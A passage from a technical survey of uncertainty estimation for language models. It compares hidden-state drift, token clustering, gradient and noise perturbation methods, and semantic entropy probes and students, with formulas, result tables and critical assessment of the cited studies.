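If the hidden states were random noise and each solution had four correct steps, the expected squared distance from the average would be 0.75 units for a correct step and 1.25 for a wrong one. In the 16 dimensions that the teacher uses, distance alone would then separate correct steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.84. Real solutions vary in length and their states are not noise, so this figure does not measure how much of the teacher's accuracy is artificial. Still, it makes the teacher's stability weak evidence for a universal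 signal.

### Drift compared directly with entropy

Most of these experiments measure detection accuracy. A more direct test is to check whether larger movements accompany a more spread-out output distribution. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) reports both for four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answering TruthfulQA questions. The table shows the average length of the hidden states, their average change from one token to the next, the ratio of these two averages, and the token entropy.

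| Model | Length | Drift | Drift ÷ length | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 6,420 | 1,601 | 0.25 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.1 | 9.7 | 0.74 | 0.570 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 567 | 303 | 0.53 | 0.374 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 137 | 67.8 | 0.49 | 0.124 |

Gemma's drift is more than 160 times Llama's, mainly because its hidden-state vectors are much longer. Adeseye and colleagues note that such differences depend on the model's architecture, including its size and how it normalises states. Raw drift therefore cannot show which of two models is more uncertain.

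They nevertheless report a positive relation between drift and entropy, with Gemma highest on both. In their discussion, they name DeepSeek as the model with the least drift, but in their measurements Llama has the least drift and the second-highest entropy. The rank correlation between drift and entropy across the four models is 0.4, or −0.2 when drift is divided by length. Neither value means much with only four points, and the models' answers were not comparable in length, averaging 26 tokens for DeepSeek and 431 for Qwen.

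A comparison between models also cannot show whether drift is a useful proxy for uncertainty within one model. Testing that would require correlating drift with uncertainty across many tokens from the same model. Even a strong correlation with token entropy would not show that drift tracks semantic entropy, because token entropy also reflects uncertainty about wording.

### Grouping the vocabulary by meaning

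Embeddings can also help with the wording problem without measuring any movement. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, March 2026) sorts a model's vocabulary into 16,000 groups of tokens with similar embeddings. One group contains "TV", "tv" and "television", and another contains "trash", "junk" and "garbage". The sorting needs no labels and has to run only once per model, which took at most 34 minutes for the models tested.

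When the model writes token $y_i$, the method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens in a set $\mathcal{T}_i$. This set contains the tokens in the same group as $y_i$, and any token that matches the beginning of the text that follows. If the answer continues with "television", for instance, the fragment "tele" also counts. The uncertainty of the whole answer is

$$U = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}_i} p(v \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

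Suppose a model gives "TV" a probability of 0.5, "television" 0.3 and "radio" 0.2, and then writes "TV". The probability of that token alone gives an uncertainty of 0.5, but grouping "TV" with "television" lowers it to 0.2. Semantic entropy makes the same correction for whole answers instead of single tokens.

Cao and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. They computed semantic entropy from samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. These are the average AUROCs over the six models:

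| Score | NQ | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, no grouping | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.718 |
| Semantic token clustering | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.774 | 0.833 | 0.714 |

The method added between 0.5% and 7.3% to the time taken to generate an answer, while semantic entropy added at least 187%. Much of its accuracy comes from the answer's probability, which alone does better than semantic entropy on TriviaQA and about as well on WebQuestions. Grouping adds a modest 0.016 to 0.041, a gain that appeared for every model and dataset. With one exception, the choice of clustering settings made little difference.

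The groups don't depend on context, so a word with two meanings may be grouped with words that fit only one of them. Words from conflicting answers can also have similar embeddings, as whole sentences can. Cao and colleagues avoid the most obvious case, neighbouring years and other numbers, by leaving numerals out of the clustering.

Grouping tokens also handles synonyms better than it handles rephrasing. If a model might answer "Paris" or "It's Paris", the method counts the choice as uncertainty because the two openings are not synonyms. The formula also multiplies probabilities without correcting for length, so longer answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a grouped probability of 0.98, has an uncertainty of 0.64. This matters much less for the test questions, which called for short answers.

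## Perturbing the model and measuring how far it moves

Drift scores measure movement that occurs anyway as a model generates an answer. Perturbation methods cause movement by making a small change that should preserve the question's meaning, such as rewording the question or adding a little noise to the computation, and then measure how much the result changes. An answer the model has learned well should stay nearly the same, but if several answers were almost equally likely, the change may be enough to replace one with another.

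### Sensitivity as a stand-in for uncertainty

Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied this idea in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression* to image models that sharpen low-resolution pictures or estimate the distance to each point in a photograph. These models output one number per pixel and no probabilities, so a single output doesn't show how uncertain the model is. The researchers ran each trained model several times with different small perturbations and used the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty. They tried flipping or rotating the picture, adding random noise to an intermediate layer, and dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values to zero.

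Their justification is a short inequality. Let Z be the output under a random perturbation, Y the right value, and C the distance between Y and the average output. Z can be no further from Y than its distance from its own average plus C, so Chebyshev's inequality gives, for any margin t greater than C,

$$P(|Z - Y| \ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{(t - C)^2}, \qquad C = |\mathbb{E}[Z] - Y|$$

Repeated runs can measure the variance, but computing C requires the right value, so the method uses the variance alone. Suppose a model outputs 10 under every perturbation and the right value is 15. The variance is 0, so the uncertainty score is also 0, even though the output is off by 5. C is 5, so the bound correctly rules out errors larger than 5 but allows any error up to that size.

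The missing term matters in practice. When Mi and colleagues added noise to a picture-sharpening model, the variance had a correlation of 0.288 with the error in individual pixels. Putting the true value of C into the bound raised the correlation to 0.583. For whole pictures, the correlation was 0.774 for one sharpening model but 0.056 for another trained with a different objective.

Unlike these image models, language models already produce an output distribution. Mi and colleagues note that, for classifiers, the entropy of the output probabilities had outperformed repeated runs with dropout. A perturbation method for language models is therefore worth its extra computation only if it improves on token probabilities.

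### What to perturb and what to measure

A method can perturb the input, the hidden states or the weights. Rewording the input is closest to the original idea, but Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping from Meaning* that a model may give very different distributions of answers to prompts with the same meaning. The entropy measured with one wording may therefore misrepresent the model's uncertainty about the question itself, and some of the sensitivity comes from the wording rather than from a lack of knowledge.

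Researchers can measure the effect of a perturbation by how far an embedding moves or how much the output changes. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* that movement alone is hard to interpret. If new weights rotated every embedding by 90 degrees, each vector of length 1 would move by 1.41, but texts with similar embeddings would still have similar embeddings. Park and colleagues therefore add random noise to an encoder's weights and count how many of an input's nearest neighbours remain its neighbours. This tests whether an embedding is a reliable basis for later tasks, not whether a language model's answer is right. Methods designed for language models mostly measure changes in the output.

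### SemGrad: finding states that represent meaning

SemGrad, the method proposed in *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* (2026), perturbs hidden states and measures how much this changes the probability of the answer the model has already written. It first finds hidden states that depend more on a question's meaning than on its wording.

To find them, the researchers had another language model write five paraphrases of each question. They then compared the hidden states at every layer for the last ten tokens of the prompt. The semantic preservation score of a layer ℓ and token position t is

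$$\mathrm{SPS}(\ell, t) = S_{\text{paraphrases}} - S_{\text{questions}}$$

The score is the average cosine similarity between versions of the same question minus the average between different questions. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.3. A state that is nearly the same for every prompt scores close to zero, even though its similarity between paraphrases is high.

For each of the three models tested, the same token position had the highest average score on all three datasets. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, it was a formatting marker that follows the question. In Mistral-Nemo-12B, it was the last token of the question. At these positions, the lower layers scored near zero and the upper half scored well. SemGrad therefore uses the states from all the upper layers except the last, which later tokens cannot attend to. This choice requires paraphrases but no labels, and only needs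 to be made once per model.

### SemGrad: replacing random pushes with a gradient

Let h be the selected hidden states joined into one vector, and let ŷ be the answer, with T tokens. The score is

$$S_{\text{SemGrad}} = \frac{1}{|h|} \Big\| \nabla_h \sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t \log p(\hat y_t \mid x, \hat y_{<t}) \Big\|_1$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ contains the rate at which the sum changes with each coordinate of h, and SemGrad averages the absolute values of its entries. The weight $\omega_t$ is the entropy of the next-token probabilities at token t, which SemGrad treats as a constant when computing the gradient. The weight reduces the influence of predictable tokens, such as the second half of a word.

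The method needs no sampling because one gradient gives the approximate effect of a small push in any direction. If g is the gradient of a log-probability, a small push d changes that log-probability by about g · d. When the components of d are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared change is about σ²‖g‖², which can be computed directly instead of estimated from many random pushes. SemGrad sums the absolute values of g's components instead of their squares, but the researchers found almost no difference between the two.

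The argument is weakened by the fact that the gradient also covers directions that change the meaning. A model that can correctly name the capitals of France and Spain should change its answer when the question switches from one country to the other. Sensitivity to that change raises the score just as much as sensitivity to a paraphrase. The researchers found that SemGrad detected errors better at states with higher preservation scores, which they take as evidence that the method works on meaning. But the model may also draw most of its information about the question from those states, which would make their gradients more informative for another reason.

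*Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings* also tests gradients with respect to the weights. Training drives this gradient towards zero when a question has a single right answer. When several answers are right, only the average gradient over those answers approaches zero, so a large gradient for one of them need not indicate uncertainty. The paper's version, ParaGrad, uses only the output matrix W. Ignoring the size of the hidden state, ParaGrad for a one-token answer with probability p is proportional to the token entropy times 1 − p, so most of its information is already in the token probabilities. HybridGrad combines ParaGrad with the embedding-gradient score and gives ParaGrad more weight when the average token entropy is low.

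### SemGrad's results and the cost of a backward pass

The table gives the average AUROC over the three models. SciQ and TriviaQA questions have one right answer, while many TruthfulQA questions have several. SAR samples five answers and gives more weight to important words and sentences.

| Score | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.750 | 0.838 | 0.605 |
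| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.652 | 0.800 | 0.631 |
| SAR, 5 samples | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.670 |
| ParaGrad | 0.750 | 0.848 | 0.670 |
| SemGrad | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.703 |
| HybridGrad | 0.753 | 0.839 | 0.705 |

SemGrad did better than semantic entropy on all three datasets, but on SciQ and TriviaQA it did slightly worse than the answer's log-probability, which takes almost no computation. Its main advantage was on TruthfulQA, where it beat SAR with every model. This is useful because a low probability is harder to interpret when a question has several valid answers. However, the result comes from a single dataset of 817 questions, and the comparison does not include single-pass token entropy. SemGrad uses that entropy as a weight, so some of the advantage may come from it.

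SemGrad needs a backward pass, which works from the answer's probability back through the layers to find the gradient. The researchers timed it with Llama-3.1-8B on an A100 GPU, processing one question at a time:

| Seconds per question | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 0.209 | 0.209 | 0.147 |
| Added by SemGrad | 0.251 | 0.258 | 0.198 |
| Added by semantic entropy | 0.375 | 0.509 | 0.579 |

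SemGrad more than doubled the time per question, but it added 33% to 66% less time than semantic entropy did. Part of the extra time comes from the software, which computes gradients for every token of the prompt, although the method needs them at only one position. A better implementation could be considerably faster.

A backward pass also needs memory, because the system must keep intermediate results from every layer, as in training. The researchers argue that sampling needs more, because the memory for stored results grows with the number of answers. Any memory advantage for SemGrad shrinks when the samples share the stored results for the prompt, as they can in modern serving systems.

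SemGrad requires access to the model's weights. It works best on short answers, because in a long answer many correct or uninformative tokens can dilute the signal from a wrong one. The tests cover only detection accuracy, so it remains unknown how closely SemGrad's scores match semantic entropy.

### Adding noise while sampling answers

Noise injection makes random changes to the model instead of calculating their effect. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary sampling draws every answer from the same model. Training on different data might have produced slightly different weights, and an answer that depends on those differences is less trustworthy. Training many models would take far too much compute, so the method imitates them by adding noise to one model.

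For each sampled answer, the method draws a vector ε whose components are uniform between 0 and α. At every token, it adds this vector to the activations of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens separately, in roughly the top third of the layers:

$$\hat h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell)} + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim U(0, \alpha)^d$$

The model then samples an answer at temperature 0.5. The method generates ten answers, each with its own noise vector, and computes the entropy of the final answers. Adding noise to the activations is roughly equivalent to changing the bias terms, the constants that each MLP block adds to its results. Because every answer in a batch can have different noise, the system doesn't need to load ten versions of the weights.

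All the selected layers share one noise vector. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so independent noise vectors would partly cancel out. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.765 without noise, 0.802 with independent noise and 0.827 with shared noise.

Liu and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. These are the average AUROCs for answer entropy from ten samples:

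| Dataset | No noise | Noise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.697 | 0.744 | 0.046 |
| CSQA (commonsense) | 0.699 | 0.719 | 0.020 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.752 | 0.763 | 0.011 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the gains are larger on GSM8K and CSQA because the models reason step by step there, which lets the effect of the noise accumulate. Noise also raised AUROC on TriviaQA, from 0.757 to 0.772 for semantic entropy and from 0.777 to 0.782 for EigenScore.

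On GSM8K, adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 improved results, but raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 did not, which suggests that noise does more than make the answers more varied. Liu and colleagues also compared the entropy from noise alone, always taking the most probable token, with the entropy from temperature alone. The Pearson correlation was 0.58, so noise and temperature reveal uncertainty on partly different questions.

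Noise injection improves the signal and adds no noticeable delay, but the model still has to generate ten answers, which takes most of the computation. The method could save computation if a few noisy samples worked as well as ten ordinary ones, but Liu and colleagues present it as a way to improve the signal from a given number of samples, not to use fewer.

### Mixing layers to imitate dropout

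Monte Carlo dropout runs a model repeatedly, setting different internal values to zero each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. *FLUE* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes MC-FLUE, a sampling procedure that imitates this method but is meant to obtain the variation from a single pass. It randomly mixes states that the model has already computed at neighbouring layers.

For each token of the answer, the method takes the states from layers a to b, written as scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. Let $C_{jk}$ be the score of vocabulary token j at layer k. One sample is

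$$o_j = \sum_{k=a}^{b} W_{kj}\, C_{jk}, \qquad (W_{aj}, \ldots, W_{bj}) \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha)$$

The Dirichlet distribution produces random positive weights that add up to one. If two layers score a token 2 and 4, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give 3.4, and other weights give other values between 2 and 4. If both layers score it 4, every mixture gives 4. The samples can therefore vary only as much as the layers' scores differ, which makes MC-FLUE closely related to layer drift. The method estimates an entropy for each token from these samples, and a small trained network combines the token values into a score for the whole answer.

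The approximation is meant to hold only where the layers are similar. Gao and colleagues choose a range of middle to upper layers in which every pair of states has an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75 (an angle of about 41 degrees). They prove that MC-FLUE's samples approach those of dropout as the similarity approaches 1 and α grows without limit. But the random weights become equal in the same limit, so the samples stop varying. The proof therefore gives little information about how much the samples vary at a similarity of 0.75, which is the quantity of interest.

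In experiments across eight models and five datasets, the average AUROC was 0.792 for FLUE and 0.802 for semantic entropy. FLUE did better than semantic entropy on TriviaQA, NQ and SQuAD, and worse on arithmetic and biomedical questions. With Llama-2-7B on a sample of SQuAD questions, FLUE took 15 minutes and semantic entropy took 76.

One model accounts for much of FLUE's deficit. With Llama-3.1-8B, FLUE averaged 0.635 and semantic entropy 0.805. Over the other seven models, FLUE was slightly ahead, at 0.814 against 0.801. It did well with the closely related Llama-3-8B, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that FLUE will work on another. Gao and colleagues also found that FLUE's token scores correlate strongly with those of a sampling method based on token entropy, which is evidence that FLUE tracks token-level uncertainty but not that it tracks semantic entropy.

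### Perturbing pictures and questions together

When a model answers questions about images, the image can be perturbed too. Slightly blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change what it shows, so a confident model should give the same answer. VL-Uncertainty, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, perturbs the image and the question by increasing amounts, collects an answer to each version, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. The perturbations replace the randomness of ordinary sampling, but the method still has to generate and compare several answers.

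*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) compared VL-Uncertainty with semantic entropy on twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With ten samples, each method took about 11 times as much computation as a single answer and had an average AUROC of 0.71. VL-Uncertainty scored 0.72 on short answers, 0.61 on single sentences and 0.73 on long answers, while semantic entropy scored 0.73, 0.64 and 0.72.

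Seifi and colleagues found that models often repeat the same short answer even at temperature 1, which leaves semantic entropy at zero. VL-Uncertainty did no better, even though it changes the input, which might be expected to make the answers vary.

A related method, VASE, contrasts a model's answers about an original picture with its answers about a noisy version, to separate the picture's influence from what the model would guess from the question alone. With five samples each, VASE averaged 0.71 and semantic entropy averaged 0.68. Here perturbation did save computation, since VASE matched ten-sample semantic entropy with about half as much.

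### Choosing the size of the perturbation

If a perturbation is so small that no answers change, or so large that they all do, the score cannot separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. Mi and colleagues call a perturbation tolerable if the average output stays close to the right value, and they found that variance tracked errors best under such perturbations. Which perturbations are tolerable depends on the task. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees does no harm when the task is to sharpen it, but it removes a cue that a model needs to judge distance, which is that floors are normally at the bottom.

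In language models, the right amount of noise also depends on the layer. On CSQA, Liu and colleagues found that the best α was 0.05 in the upper layers but 0.01 in the lower and middle ones, where a change affects everything that follows. The type of noise matters as well. Dropping 1% of the values in the upper MLP blocks reduced answer accuracy from 70.1% to 67.5%, while accuracy was 70.8% with additive noise.

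Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model and dataset, using validation questions with known answers. They also tried a single setting for Llama-3.2-3B, scaled to the size of the model's activations. On GSM8K, the single setting raised the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.799 and the separately tuned α raised it to 0.827, so almost half of the larger gain depended on tuning for the dataset. On TriviaQA, the single setting worked nearly as well as the tuned one.

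Park and colleagues choose the noise level without labels, by picking the one that spreads their scores most widely over a set of reference inputs. This avoids levels at which every input looks equally stable or unstable. The same procedure might be worth trying with language models when no labelled questions are available, although a wide spread does not guarantee that the scores correlate with correctness.

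SemGrad avoids choosing a perturbation size by using a gradient, which measures the effect of an infinitesimally small change to a hidden state. But a gradient describes the output only very close to that state. If the output is flat there but changes abruptly a little further away, the gradient misses a change that a finite perturbation could detect.

### Answers that are stable and wrong

No choice of size makes up for the missing term C, because a wrong answer can be as stable as a right one. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* reports that Llama-3.1-8B made more errors with low token entropy on SciQ than on TriviaQA. SemGrad's formula suggests that its score depends on how sharply the output distribution is peaked, although the researchers describe the method as independent of this. When the model gives a token a probability close to 1, both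 the entropy weight and the gradient of the log-probability normally approach zero, so a wrong answer written with near certainty gets almost the same score as a right one.

Noise injection may catch some errors that ordinary sampling misses, because an answer can stay the same across random seeds and still depend on small details of the weights. An error that training has reinforced many times is less likely to depend on such details, and a model may repeat it for every paraphrase and noise vector.

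## Training a probe to predict the sampled uncertainty

Noise injection still generates ten answers to every question, and SemGrad adds a backward pass to each one. A probe avoids both because it learns from answers that researchers sample in advance. They compute the uncertainty of each training question from those answers and train the probe, a small model, to predict it from a hidden state. For a new question, the system only has to feed the probe a hidden state that the language model computes anyway.

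The probe requires sampled answers only for training. Kossen and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024, sampled 20,000 answers in their short-answer experiments, ten for each of 2,000 training questions. Measuring semantic entropy directly takes ten extra answers for every question a user asks, so after about 2,000 user questions the probe has saved as many answers as its training required. A developer who updates the language model may have to repeat the sampling and train a new probe, because the old one may not work on the new hidden states.

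### Building a semantic entropy probe

For each training question, the language model writes one answer, always choosing the most probable token, and the software stores a hidden state h from one layer and one token position. The model then writes ten more answers at temperature 1, which the software uses to calculate the question's discrete semantic entropy. This doesn't require knowing which answers are right, so the training questions could come from any suitable collection of prompts.

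Kossen and colleagues divide the entropies into a low class and a high class. They choose the threshold γ that leaves the least variation within the classes:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_\gamma \Big[ \sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma} (H_j - \bar H_{\text{high}})^2 \Big]$$

Here $H_j$ is the entropy of question j, and the barred values are the class averages. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.33, 1.61 and 2.03. A threshold between 0.33 and 1.61 gives a total squared deviation of 0.16. Moving it below 0.33 or above 1.61 raises the total to more than 1.5.

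A logistic regression then learns to predict the class:

$$P(\text{high} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A hidden state of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so the probe consists of 4,096 weights w and one constant b. A single pass through the language model uses about seven billion weights, so the probe adds negligible computation.

The hidden state can come from the last token of the answer or the prompt. Using the prompt's last token saves more computation, because the system has the predicted uncertainty before it writes an answer. It could then decline to answer or look up a source first.

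### How well the probe predicts high entropy

Kossen and colleagues tested probes on four models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and BioASQ. With short answers, the probes predicted high entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes applied to the prompt alone did slightly worse than probes applied to the end of the answer.

This AUROC measures fidelity rather than detection accuracy, because the probe separates high-entropy questions from low-entropy ones, whether or not the answers are right. It is also coarser than rank correlation. If a probe separated two equally large classes perfectly but ordered the questions within each class at random, its AUROC would be 1 and its rank correlation with semantic entropy would average 0.75, assuming no ties.

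The best layer depended on the answer's length. The AUROC rose towards the last layers for short answers, but peaked more often in the middle layers for full sentences. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the last layers mainly serve to predict the next token, which in a sentence often depends more on grammar than on the answer's content.

One of the highest AUROCs was for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, where it was very high even in the early layers. BioASQ is the only one of the four datasets with many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings, so their entropy is usually low. Llama-2-7B answers fewer than half of the BioASQ questions correctly, and its entropy is often high on those that aren't yes-or-no. A probe could therefore do well just by recognising yes-or-no questions, without detecting how uncertain the model is about each one.

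Kossen and colleagues checked that the probes respond to uncertainty itself by changing the model's uncertainty. TriviaQA comes with passages that contain the answers, but the other experiments left these passages out. Adding the passage before the question raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. Most of the probe's predicted probabilities of high entropy were around 0.9 without the passage, and they shifted clearly downwards with it, even though the probe had been trained only on prompts without passages.

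Since the question stayed the same, the probe can't be reacting only to the question's topic or form. It could still be reacting to the presence of a long passage. Adding an irrelevant passage of the same length would test this. The change in uncertainty was also unusually large. This test started from 26% accuracy, whereas Llama-2-7B answered 64.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly in the main short-answer experiments.

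### Correctness probes

A correctness probe uses the same hidden states and the same logistic regression, but learns from answers marked right or wrong. Kadavath and colleagues proposed an early version in 2022, called "P(I know)". This kind of probe is trained directly for detection accuracy rather than to reproduce semantic entropy. Training it requires a reference answer for every question, but only one generated answer per question.

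Semantic entropy probes and correctness probes detected wrong answers about equally well on questions like those in the training data. Averaged over datasets, the difference in AUROC ranged from 0.020 in favour of correctness probes to 0.028 in favour of semantic entropy probes, depending on the model. Phillips and colleagues later found that correctness probes did better on both TriviaQA and MMLU.

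When Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the others, semantic entropy probes scored higher for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. They still did not match semantic entropy, which needs no training data, so its performance doesn't drop when the questions change.

The two kinds of probe in this comparison often used different layers. For the summary results, the researchers combined five neighbouring layers for each kind, choosing those that worked best on data similar to the training data. For Mistral-7B, these were layers 28 to 32 for semantic entropy and 12 to 16 for correctness. Layer choice probably doesn't explain all of the semantic entropy probes' advantage, because they also transferred better when both kinds used the same layer, in Mistral-7B and in Llama-2-7B.

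Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the hidden states should contain it, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside the model and on noisy grading. Their probes did predict entropy more accurately than correctness, which supports this. The second is that a correctness probe learns shortcuts specific to its dataset. If a model answers geography questions well and sport questions badly, a probe can score well by detecting the subject, but this won't help on a dataset with different subjects. The yes-or-no questions in BioASQ show that entropy probes can learn shortcuts too, so the two kinds of probe differ only in how much they rely on them.

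### Predicting a distribution of answers

A semantic entropy probe returns one number, which doesn't describe the possible answers. Semantic Self-Distillation, the method of Phillips and colleagues, predicts where the answers would lie in embedding space. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to imitate the output of a "teacher" that needs more compute. Here the teacher is the set of answers that the language model gives when sampled repeatedly.

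For each of 4,000 training prompts, the language model writes 32 answers at temperature 1, and a separate encoder turns each into an embedding. The researchers keep the 16 directions in which the embeddings vary most. The student reads the hidden state h of the prompt's last token at one layer and predicts a mixture of K Gaussian distributions over the answer embedding z:

$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(h)\, \mathcal{N}\big(z;\, \mu_k(h),\, \Sigma_k(h)\big)$$

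Each component has a weight $\pi_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a diagonal covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which sets its width in each direction. Ideally, each component covers one possible meaning. Training adjusts the student to maximize the probability of the 32 real embeddings under the mixture. The student has between 600,000 and 10 million parameters, compared with 3 to 8 billion for the language models in the tests.

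The uncertainty score is the order-2 Rényi entropy of the mixture:

$$H_2 = -\log \int q(z \mid h)^2 \, dz = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_i \pi_j \, \mathcal{N}(\mu_i;\, \mu_j,\, \Sigma_i + \Sigma_j)$$

The integral measures how likely two independent draws are to land at the same point, so it is larger when the distribution is more concentrated. The double sum gives its exact value with K² terms, at most 100 in these experiments. Ordinary entropy has no exact formula for a Gaussian mixture and would require sampling or an approximation.

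For example, in one dimension, a single component with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an entropy of −1.04. Entropies of continuous distributions can be negative, and only the differences matter here. Splitting the component into two equal ones one unit apart raises the entropy to −0.34, an increase of log 2, or 0.69. If the two centres are only 0.1 apart, the entropy rises only to −0.92. The score therefore depends on how different the meanings are, as does the dispersion of sampled answers.

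The widths of the components can affect the score much more than their number. Splitting one component into ten of the same width adds at most log 10, or 2.30, to the score, while doubling the width in all 16 directions adds 16 × log 2, or 11.1. With a single component, the score is half the log-determinant of the covariance plus a constant, the same quantity that motivates EigenScore. The experimental results are consistent with width having a large effect. Students with one component had an average AUROC of 0.648 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.666 for students with ten, and the best student for Ministral-8B had one component.

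Training the student requires no entailment checks, but Phillips and colleagues needed them to choose its input layer. They first trained semantic entropy probes on every layer, then used the layer whose probe predicted entropy best. The student also requires more sampling than a semantic entropy probe, at 128,000 answers per language model. They note that reinforcement learning already produces many answers per prompt, which could reduce the extra sampling. But a model changes during that training, so answers from its earlier versions would reflect a different output distribution from the final model's.

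### Fidelity and its effect on detection

Phillips and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation, over 1,000 TriviaQA questions, between the student's entropy and the dispersion of the teacher's 32 embeddings. They then compared many students that differed in language model and network design. Students with higher fidelity generally detected wrong answers better; the rank correlation between fidelity and AUROC was 0.65.

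Some students barely followed the teacher. The worst were students of Qwen3-4B, several of which had a fidelity near zero. The researchers conclude that the relevant information isn't accessible from the chosen hidden state. Making the student wider or deeper had almost no effect on AUROC, which also suggests that the input limits performance rather than the size of the network.

They therefore gave the student more input. One version received the joined states of the three deepest layers, and another received the average of the ten deepest layers. Each cell in the table gives fidelity and then AUROC, averaged over 16 student designs.

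| Language model | One selected layer | Three deepest, joined | Ten deepest, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.315 / 0.660 | 0.196 / 0.628 | 0.251 / 0.641 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.418 / 0.712 | 0.430 / 0.727 | 0.420 / 0.722 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.597 / 0.721 | 0.634 / 0.739 | 0.603 / 0.724 |

The richer inputs helped Llama and Ministral a little and hurt Qwen. Phillips and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting, since more inputs require more training data. Another possible cause is that neither richer input includes the layer selected for Qwen3-4B, number 20 of 36. But leaving out the selected layer doesn't always hurt, since Llama's three deepest layers exclude its selected layer and still gave better results.

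The best fidelity in the table, 0.634, is only moderate, and higher fidelity does not always improve detection much. Ministral's students had much higher fidelity than Llama's (0.597 against 0.418), but their AUROC was only 0.009 higher. Phillips and colleagues recommend measuring fidelity on held-out questions before relying on a student. This is sensible and needs no reference answers, but it can only identify students that fail to learn from the teacher, not show whether the teacher's own signal is good.

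### How a student can beat its teacher

On TriviaQA, the student detected wrong answers better than the teacher's dispersion for four of the seven language models, with an average AUROC of 0.708 against 0.699. The student can outperform the teacher even though it learns about uncertainty only from the teacher's samples, because it learns from 4,000 questions, while the teacher scores each question using only the 32 answers sampled for it.

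Pooling questions in training reduces the effect of chance in sampling. If a model gives the same answer 97% of the time, all 32 samples will agree in 38% of cases (0.97³²), and the dispersion will then be zero if the wording is also the same. A student trained on many similar questions can predict their typical dispersion, regardless of which samples were drawn for this one.

The student can also detect errors that the model repeats every time. Suppose a model always gives the same wrong birthplace for a little-known composer but gives varying answers about most other little-known composers. The teacher's dispersion for this question is zero, as it is for a question the model always answers correctly. The student may still assign the question a high entropy, because its hidden state resembles those for the other composers, and so detect an error that the teacher misses. Phillips and colleagues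 think this smoothing accounts for part of the student's success.

The comparison also favours the student because reducing the embeddings to 16 numbers makes the student's task easier and removes information that the teacher could use. The table shows the average AUROC on TriviaQA as more numbers are kept, using the best student design for each language model.

| Numbers per embedding | Teacher's dispersion | Student |
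|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.699 | 0.708 |
| 32 | 0.724 | 0.706 |
| 64 | 0.747 | 0.701 |
| 128 | 0.757 | 0.703 |

The student beats the teacher only at 16 numbers. With 128, the teacher leads by 0.054. The student's score also benefits from choosing the best design for each model. Averaged over all designs, it was about 0.66, lower than the teacher's at any size. On MMLU, also with 16 numbers, the student beat the teacher for only one of the seven models. Smoothing may well be real, but these results don't show that a student usually beats a teacher with full embeddings.

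### New datasets and individual answers

Phillips and colleagues also tested three students on the dataset they had not been trained on. Their average AUROC was 0.04 lower on TriviaQA and 0.05 lower on MMLU than that of students trained on the target dataset. On MMLU, the average fell from 0.641 to 0.588, so the students lost more than a third of their advantage over the chance level of 0.5.

Because the student predicts a whole distribution, it can also score an answer by how probable its embedding is under that distribution. This score worked very well for recognising answers that belonged to a different question. Its AUROC was above 0.95 for most of the language models, and between 0.75 and 0.84 when the student was trained on the other dataset. The AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was only 0.52 to 0.62.

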